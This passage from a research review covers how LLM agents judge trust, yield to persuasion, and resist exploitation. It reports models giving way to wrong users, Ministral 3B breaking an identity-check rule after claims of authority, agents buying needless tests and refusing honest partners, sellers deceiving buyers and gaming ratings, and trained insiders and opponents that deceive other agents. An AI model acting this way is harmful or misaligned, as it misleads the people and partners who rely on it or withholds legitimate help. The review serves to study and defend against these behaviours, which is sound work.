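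The GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Three small Ministral models did so in 53 to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55 to 97% and Llama 3.3 70B in 96 to 100%. When the user was right, every model outside the GPT-6 pair corrected itself at least 79% of the time. Llama's corrections don't show that it could tell when a user was right, because it also gave way in nearly every conversation where the user was wrong.

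To separate a model's ability to tell the two cases apart from its general readiness to give way, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(rate of giving way to a right user) − z(rate of giving way to a wrong user),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations. The 80% warning sign in the example has a d′ of about 1.7. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, so they were about as discerning as that sign. DeepSeek and the Ministral models scored below 0.9, which is no better than a sign that is right two-thirds of the time. Llama gave way too often for a reliable estimate.

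When the user cited a textbook that the models couldn't consult, five of the seven models became more likely to give way, and four of them became worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have become better at telling the difference. More forceful wording had little effect, though it made the GPT-6 models give way less often.

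The researchers also tried telling models to change an answer only for reasons that survive a re-check. When the user claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's concessions to a wrong user from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%. If the same rates applied to the deals in the example, Llama's average would rise from −0.94 to 0.30 points when half its partners are honest, but fall from 2.19 to 0.97 when 90% are. GPT-6 Luna also gave way less often to both right and wrong users, and became no better at telling them apart. Defensive prompts in negotiations may similarly make an agent tougher without helping it judge whom to trust.

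The models did much better when the right decision depended on a fact they could check. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule under pressure, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B instead refused half of all verified users.

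### How trust forms, breaks and recovers

When an agent must pay to check a partner, the number of checks it makes is evidence of how much it trusts that partner. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this idea in a game. Four agents must find a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows only its own part. In each round, an agent can pay a coin to check another part, offer a complete password, or pass. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the agent that offered it. If no one offers a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

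Three of the four agents were copies of the model being tested. The fourth was a program that gave right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen set. The other agents never saw its errors directly but could infer them from conflicting answers or from a teammate's death. Chen compared each model with the same model without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game with no memory | With a reliable partner | After one failure in the first game |
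|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models reduced their checking by 58 to 85% when the partner was reliable. A single early failure made no difference to Sonnet's average, but it eliminated all the trust that Gemini 3.1 Pro would otherwise have placed in the partner, even though the partner was right in the next ten games. At the rates in the earlier example, ten kept deals would far outweigh one broken one, so Gemini 3.1 Pro seems too suspicious, although its average includes the games right after the failure.

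The agents responded to the timing of a partner's failures as well as their number. When one partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner and Opus 53%. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, those shares were only 24% and 37%, even though the partner had failed more recently.

Chen also had the partner fail twice after three good games, as a cheat might after earning trust. Opus's checks rose to 2.51 a game and Sonnet's to 2.87. By the last three games, Opus was aiming 39% of its checks at this partner, compared with 55% when the two failures had come at the start, so the good start made Opus somewhat more forgiving. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious when the failures followed a good start. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at this partner, compared with 82% after early failures, and Gemini aimed 43%, compared with 21%. That reaction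 is safer against a cheat that earns trust first, though each result comes from only about ten runs.

GPT-5.1 earned the most in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. Nearly all of Flash's deaths resulted from caution, since they came in rounds where no one offered a password. But the penalty for hesitating is severe in this game, whereas a buyer can often walk away and lose little. The game also seems to reward infrequent checking more than learning whom to check. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4 mini outscored both Claude models, although it barely adjusted its checking.

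### Needless checks and safeguards

Chen's game shows how trust changes but not how much checking would have been right. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculated the best choice at every point in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about relying on a fallible partner.

Suppose an agent can let a partner do a final job for free or pay 3.50 for a guaranteed backup, and failure would cost 12. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at this kind of job. Good partners succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. If the partner succeeds at a small first job, the chance that it is good rises to 87.5%. But a software change may alter its ability before the final job, which lowers that chance to 72.5% and gives it a 73.5% chance of succeeding. Relying on the partner then has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup's fee. If the partner had failed the first job,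 the expected cost would be 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. The same calculation applies to a co-agent whose owner has changed its model or instructions, because old evidence then counts for less.

In 74 of the scenarios, the first decision was whether to pay for a test of a partner. A test was worth its price in 42 of these scenarios, and none was in the other 32.

| Model | All three decisions right (all scenarios) | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
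|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Overall, the models bought a test in 48% of the cases where they shouldn't have and skipped one in only 7% of the cases where they needed one. In 61 of the 108 needless purchases, the result could not have improved any later decision. So the models' typical error was too much caution, whereas exploiters depend on agents being too little cautious.

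Several models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more up front but showed whether a particular partner was reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the initially cheaper option in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in 14 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Yet in seven matched scenarios where a paid audit offered the same information, Sonnet bought the audit every time.

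These partners could fail but had no reason to lie. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues studied whether models take a speaker's motives into account, such as a seller's interest in a sale. According to Chu and Huang, the models did so in controlled tasks, but less consistently with realistic advertising.

### Knowing whom to distrust without acting on it

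An agent can judge its partners correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama rated its GPT partners as almost certain to cheat but still ordered the cheap dish, the cooperative choice, in about a third of its rounds.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested this with a partner that was actually hostile. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, and one had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, and there was always a deal that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote. After each negotiation, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness, and they carried only these scores into the next one.

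By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments. The table shows how often groups of Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached a deal when one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer. Ranges cover three scoring methods.

| What the honest agents had | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores, with no advice on using them | 35.5–45.0% |
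| The same scores, with advice | 61.5–66.0% |
| Random scores, with advice | 55.5% |
| Identical scores for everyone, with advice | 49.0% |

The scores alone did not help. Advice on how to use them raised the rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points, although the result with random scores suggests that some of this gain came from the advice itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash also identified the saboteur reliably, but advice raised its rate by no more than 4 points.

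The agents mostly erred by refusing honest partners. When an offer was good enough for them to accept, they approved it only 48 to 60% of the time if it came from an honest agent, and 15 to 28% of the time if it came from the saboteur. Their private reasoning shows that some were holding out for more from a partner they trusted. Others assumed that the saboteur's vote would defeat the deal and voted no themselves, which ensured that it failed.

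Better estimates of reliability may not be enough to fix this. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probability that each partner was reliable. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five. Most of their decisions were already right, which limited the room to improve. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash adjusted to a partner's record in the right direction but bought too much protection. After a success they bought a stricter contract when the ordinary one would do, and after a failure they bought a full guarantee when the stricter contract was enough.

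### Judging peers by their record

An agent that can't judge an argument can check how often the speaker has been right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that ordinary training doesn't teach models to do this. They trained small models to answer questions with the help of two peers. One peer had been right in all five earlier rounds, and the other had been wrong in all five. At test time, the researchers switched the peers' roles, so the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer.

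Qwen 2.5-3B depended heavily on its peers but mostly ignored their history. A model that relied on that history should have failed badly, but when Qwen could read its peers' reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

In the researchers' remedy, the agent first reads only the record and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the question, the peers' answers and its own profiles, but not the record. Judging the peers before it sees their answers keeps a persuasive answer from distracting it.

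In the harder tests, one of four peers was always right and the other three defended wrong answers. A single correct peer had prevented most errors in the quiz experiments, but here the agent had to work out which peer was right. The table shows accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions for models that had no extra training and saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning.

| Model | Alone | Peers without a record | Peers with a record | Trusted peer turns false |
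|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

The models that gained most from the record also lost most when the trusted peer was wrong and a previously unreliable one was right. Gemini scored about 12 points higher with the record than without it when the trusted peer stayed reliable, but about 38 points lower when that peer gave a wrong answer. Using the record therefore helps overall only if trusted peers are wrong on fewer than about a quarter of questions. The break-even point is similar for the other two models, though GPT-5-mini gained and lost much less.

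These records were unusually clear, since one peer had always been right and the others always wrong. Making the agent work out its own answer first gave some protection. On a harder set of science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 35% when every peer was wrong, and 55% when it also had its own answer. It had scored 72.5% without any record.

### Behaving well first and cheating later

A cheat can deliberately build a good record before betraying its partner. If all deals are the same size, the betrayal does the victim little harm. In the first example, the victim earns 15 points from five kept deals and loses 5 when it is betrayed, so it is still 10 points ahead. But if the sixth deal is ten times as large, the victim loses 50 points and ends up 35 behind.

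An agent can limit this by never risking more on a partner than it has already gained from that partner. After a partner keeps five deals, the agent could accept one up to three times the usual size and at worst break even. The first deal still requires some unearned trust, and this rule would delay large deals with honest partners.

Cheats also have more reason to betray when they are about to leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left. In the paper's own simulated market, GPT-4o agents sold goods to other GPT-4o agents. Buyers saw a seller's claims and past ratings but learned the true quality only after paying, and new ratings appeared after a delay. The sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system on their own initiative.

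Shared reputation records would let an agent learn from other agents' dealings with a partner before risking anything itself. That requires honest ratings, and in Microsoft's network of agents, one attacker made several accounts vouch for one another. Models must also use the information sensibly. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, cooperation fell when models were also given the records of a partner's past partners.

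Reputation also depends on lasting identities, because a cheat that can take a new name for free can discard a bad record. Suppose that, of 100 agents, 90 are honest and use one name each, while 10 are cheats and use six names each. Others then meet 150 apparent newcomers, of which only 90, or 60%, are honest. This is below the 62.5% threshold, so an agent should refuse every newcomer, including the honest ones. Charging for new names, or tying each name to an identified owner, would make it harder to start again, but neither would stop a cheat that needs to succeed only once.

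A deposit makes the agent less dependent on judging its partner. If the partner puts up b points that go to the agent after a betrayal, cooperation pays when the chance of honesty exceeds

(5 − b) / (8 − b).

A deposit of 3 lowers the threshold from 62.5% to 40%, and a deposit of 5 removes it. Deposits also give the partner less reason to cheat. Deception fell when Lei and colleagues let sellers back their claims with deposits, which buyers could collect by proving a claim false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* similarly points to rules that make honesty the best strategy, so that no one has to detect lies afterwards. But someone must hold the deposit and settle disputes. It is also much harder for a buyer to prove that a seller lied about its lowest price than to prove that goods were worse than advertised.

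## Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

Deposits and shared records protect an agent by changing its surroundings. Developers can also train the agent to respond better to cheats, but this is easy to get wrong. Piche and colleagues trained models in repeated games and found that every model became greedy when rewarded for its own results, while greedy partners exploited the agents trained on joint results.

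### Helping those who have helped

Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how much credit each move receives during training. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed it for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a move is its advantage, which is how much more the agent earned from that point on than it usually earns from the same situation. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative one less likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. For agent 1 in round t, the credit becomes

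A₁(t) + βγ × H × A₂(t), where H = γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …

A₂(t) is the other player's advantage in the current round, and β sets the strength of the added term. H measures how well agent 1 has fared, with recent rounds counting most because γ is slightly below 1. The added term gives credit to moves that help the other player when agent 1 has fared well (H is positive), and to moves that hurt the other player when agent 1 has fared badly (H is negative).

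Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the other player, and that defecting has the opposite effects. Only one earlier round counts, and the agent's advantage in it was either +2 or −2. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, H is 1.8 or −1.8, which gives these credits:

| Move | Ordinary training | After a good round | After a bad round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −1 + 4.86 = 3.86 | −1 − 4.86 = −5.86 |
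| Defect | 1 | 1 − 4.86 = −3.86 | 1 + 4.86 = 5.86 |

Ordinary training favours defection in both cases. With the added term, the agent learns to cooperate after being treated well and defect after being treated badly, much like tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues derive the term from self-interest. They assume the other player chooses a move more often when it expects more reward from that move. An agent can then encourage the other player to repeat a helpful move by making sure that player does well afterwards. They prove LOLA, the earlier method that anticipates an opponent's learning, contains a similar product of the two players' advantages. Advantage Alignment gets this effect without simulating the opponent's next learning step, so it needs far less computation.

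The added term is provably zero when the players are already in a Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the method does not push agents out of it once they have settled there.

### Results in repeated games

Piche and colleagues used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the opponent in half the training games was an earlier version of the agent instead of the current one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned close to the full 3 points a round when they played each other. The table shows points per round in the two dividing games, averaged over eight training runs.

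| Pairing | Trust-and-Split | Game without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 to 30.0 | 82.0 to 86.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 17.5 to 50.6 | 68.3 to 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 44.9 to 37.1 | 134.0 to 102.7 |

In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent earned 50.6 against a cooperator but only 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent. Two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other earned 41.6 each, so an agent facing one did better by using Advantage Alignment than by being greedy.

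A stronger test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it. An opponent trained this way against GPT-OSS-120B learned to deceive it, while opponents trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. Each attack on the Advantage Alignment agents took about 12 hours on one H100 chip, compared with 56 for the attack on GPT-OSS-120B. The larger target probably also ran more slowly, so the hours don't show which attacker had more practice.

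Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in either dividing game. In those games, an agent has to work out what counts as cooperating in each round, and in Trust-and-Split it also has to exchange honest messages.

### Where Advantage Alignment failed

The eight runs in Trust-and-Split averaged 41.6 points a round, but two of them ended in constant greed. If those two earned 27.5 points a round, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

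The failed runs may also explain why the agents seemed to take advantage of unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the two greedy agents from those runs earned 50.6 and left their partners 17.5, as ordinary greedy agents did, then the six successful agents earned about 43 and left their partners about 44. In the game without messages, the same calculation gives about 131 for the six successful agents and 114 for their partners, so they probably did exploit cooperators a little in that game.

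The method also failed with another model, Olmo3 7B. All three attempts broke down after about 400 training steps, when the model began producing malformed text. Piche and colleagues had reused the settings chosen for Qwen, so other settings might have worked.

Even with Qwen, β, the strength of the added term, had to be chosen carefully. If β was too small, the agents became greedy. If it was too large, they could gain credit by doing badly themselves, because a negative H multiplied by the negative value for harm to the other player is positive. They could then learn to prefer mutual harm.

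Training also requires access to both players' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. A company can access both when its agent trains against copies of itself, but not when it trains against a rival's agent whose payoffs are secret.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more than two players, which multiplies H by the sum of everyone else's advantages. Because all the others get the same weight, the formula does not by itself direct retaliation at the player who cheated. In a group of five with one cheat, an agent that had fared badly would also get credit for hurting the three other honest members.

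### Practising against a persuasive liar

Retaliation is little help to an agent that believes a false argument. Ju and colleagues, whose trained insider persuaded honest agents in debates to adopt wrong answers, used the same insider to train those agents to resist:

1. They ran debates with the insider and saved what each honest agent had read before replying.
2. For each saved point, they had the agent's model write several new replies.
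3. They looked up the answer that the same agent had given at the same point in a debate on the same question without the insider.
4. They trained the model to prefer replies with that answer over replies with a different one.

The procedure needs no answer key. It produced about 6,300 pairs of replies. The insider used to create them was an earlier version of the one in the final test. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy.

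| Fourth member | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| The study's own insider | 25.4% | 68.8% |
| A persuader from an earlier study | 42.8% | 68.1% |

The agents had never practised against the earlier study's persuader, so their resistance carried over to at least one new attacker. But no one retrained either attacker against the defended agents, and an insider that could practise on them might find arguments that still worked.

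Defences that hide suspicious messages helped much less. The best of three raised accuracy under attack from 25.4% to 46.1%. It removed the dissenting answer with the least support, so it would also remove a correct answer given by only one honest member.

### The cost to honest debate

After Ju and colleagues' training, the agents were slightly more accurate when there was no attack. This is weak evidence that they still listened to honest peers, because honest debate adds little accuracy anyway. The answer they learned to keep came from a debate, so training did not simply teach them to repeat their first answer. Ju and colleagues didn't count how often the agents accepted a valid correction.

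Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested whether models resist false arguments and accept good ones. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to later in the conversation. They used these scores to build examples of good resistance and good acceptance, then trained models on one type or on equal numbers of both.

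The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first column gives how often the model adopted a false claim after it was given arguments for that claim. The other two columns give its trivia accuracy before and after a user said it was probably wrong and asked whether it was sure.

| Training | Adopted false claims | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
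| Resistance only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Acceptance only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training only on resistance protected the model best against false claims, but the model also answered far fewer questions correctly before anyone challenged it. This initial accuracy varied widely between runs. Training on both types preserved the model's accuracy and most of the protection.

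In another test, half the questions called for keeping an answer and half for changing it, so always doing one or the other would score 50%. Three models averaged 48.9% before training and 63.9% after balanced training. They got better at telling the cases apart but were still wrong more than a third of the time.

Balanced training also helped in honest teams. Before training, when Llama-3.1-70B worked with a weaker 8B model, accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points if the wrong agent spoke first. Training nearly removed this effect and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

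However, the method needs questions with known answers. The trained model changes its answer mainly when the alternative seems more plausible than its own, so a deceptive agent may still persuade it by making a false answer seem plausible.

### Keeping a user's secrets

A buyer can lose money by revealing its price limit, even if nobody deceives it. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to protect their principals from such leaks and to ignore manipulated evidence. They wrote 10,298 scenarios, including bargaining, complaints and financial advice.

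To train against leaks, they gave each of the agent's replies to an opponent model that couldn't see the user's private information. The opponent inferred what it could, and a judge model compared its guesses with the truth. The reward was

U − 0.5 × L,

where U measures progress on the user's task and L is the share of private information recovered, weighted by how harmful its disclosure would be. A reply with U = 0.67 and L = 0.6 earns 0.37, and the same progress without a leak earns 0.67. A refusal that makes no progress earns nothing, so an agent can't do well by staying silent.

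One method of training against manipulation mixed false endorsements and similar material into the evidence for a decision. The agent received the highest reward when it chose the option that the legitimate evidence supported and cited that evidence in its reasoning.

| Model | Information leaked | Task progress | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
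| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| GPT-5.5, no loyalty training | 19% | 65% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no loyalty training | 11% | 66% | 88% |

After training, Llama leaked less than either commercial model but still made more wrong decisions when the evidence included manipulation. Its remaining leaks often came from over-explaining, such as adding an unrequested supporting fact to a legitimate request.

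The agents seem to have learned to keep secrets without learning to deceive. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, with similar rates before and after training.

The opponent did not learn during training, so an agent might have adapted to its habits. But Qwen3-4B kept 87% of its reduction in leaks, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 83%, when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced that opponent. Having an opponent that actively drew inferences also helped reduce leaks, as the trained Qwen model leaked 23 percentage points more when the judge instead checked replies directly against a list of secrets.

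The main leak test scores single replies, so it doesn't show what an opponent could infer over a long negotiation. It also treats withholding private information as always best. With an honest partner, revealing some priorities can help both sides find a better deal, but the reward doesn't measure that gain directly.

### When the adversaries keep training too

A deployed agent may face opponents that improve in response to its defences. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated this on a simplified map of New York. In each round, 150 navigators tried to reach their destinations while 100 adversaries, posing as ordinary travellers, tried to talk them into passing billboards. Both sides started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and were retrained between rounds on examples of good and bad journeys.

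| Measure | Start | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Passed a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Reached the destination without passing one | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Rejected an adversary's suggestion at once | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Rejected an honest navigator's suggestion | 88.2% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

By round 10, 17 more navigators reached their destinations than at the start, but 16 of those 17 passed a billboard on the way. Round 8 was the safest, but its advantage over the start was only eight navigators, which could easily be chance.

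The navigators ignored most suggestions, following 7.3% of adversaries' suggestions and 16.5% of honest ones in round 10. Their ability to tell the two apart rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 on the d′ scale used earlier for corrections and manipulation, where a warning sign that is right two-thirds of the time scores about 0.9.

Rejecting the first bad suggestion also gave little protection, since 84.6% of the navigators that did so still ended up at a billboard. Navigators passed a billboard in 56.6% of cases after one contact with an adversary and in 94.8% after repeated contact. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main danger is repeated pressure over several turns.

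That may be right, but the study counts every visit to a billboard, including accidental ones. Longer journeys also give a navigator more chances to meet adversaries and to pass billboards. We would need a simulation without adversaries to tell how many visits persuasion caused.

The unchanged billboard rate also doesn't prove that the navigators learned nothing, because the adversaries were improving too. Testing the final navigators against the original adversaries would separate the two effects. Still, the result is a reason for caution about defences tested only against opponents that don't adapt.

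### Comparing the training methods

The methods address different harms, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The table sets out the evidence for each.

| Method | Familiar adversaries | New adversaries | Honest partners | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Practised only with copies of itself | Lost little to greedy agents, and an opponent trained against it cooperated | 83% of the best possible score with itself | About 48 hours on an H100 per Trust-and-Split run, some of which fail |
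| Practice against an insider | Accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 69% | From 43% to 68% with another persuader | No drop in accuracy, but corrections not counted | Training a strong attacker first |
| Balanced persuasion training | Kept good answers and accepted corrections more often | False claims adopted 23% of the time, down from 61% | Small gain in team accuracy | Questions with known answers |
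| Loyalty training | Leaks fell by 31 to 44 percentage points | 83 to 87% of the reduction remained | More task progress, but the value of sharing information not tested | Thousands of scenarios, an opponent and a judge |
| Repeated retraining in *CONSCIENTIA* | No clear fall in billboard visits | Adversaries changed every round | Followed honest advice slightly more often | Retraining both sides each round |

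Advantage Alignment has the best evidence of resistance to exploitation, because it is the only method here tested with a new opponent trained directly against the finished agent. Practice against an insider and loyalty training produced larger changes, but the new adversaries in those tests had not learned to overcome the defence.

The methods might work well together, because an agent trained to retaliate may still reveal its price limit, and one that keeps secrets may still cooperate too long after a betrayal. But they could also conflict. For example, an agent that learns to reveal less may find it harder to establish the honest communication that Trust-and-Split rewards.

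### How much loss does conditional cooperation prevent?

The experiments with small reinforcement learners suggested that conditional cooperation would remove most of the loss from exploitation. A test of this would compare how an unconditional cooperator, a conditional cooperator, and a greedy agent each score against a greedy opponent. The greedy agent's score minus the unconditional cooperator's score is the loss that an agent could avoid by never cooperating.

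| Game | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Greedy agent | Avoidable loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment | 17.5 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 87% |
| Game without messages, Advantage Alignment | 68.3 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 96% |

The averages for Advantage Alignment include two failed runs, in which the agents resisted greedy opponents by acting greedily themselves. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six still prevented about 83% of the avoidable loss.

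Duque and colleagues' gridworld results support the same conclusion. In the Coin Game, their agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them. In Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players take too many, five copies of the trained agent shared an orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained at length to exploit the game scores 1, the best of ten training runs averaged 1.63, while no other method averaged more than 0.94.

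The proposition therefore holds in these repeated games, for both language models and small networks. However, an Advantage Alignment agent still earns much less with a greedy partner (26.2) than when it cooperates with an agent like itself (41.6).

These games also make cheating easy to see. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so an agent can discover a lie and respond. In a price negotiation, a buyer may never learn the seller's true limit, and so can't retaliate against a lie about it. Retaliation also doesn't help when the two sides meet only once.
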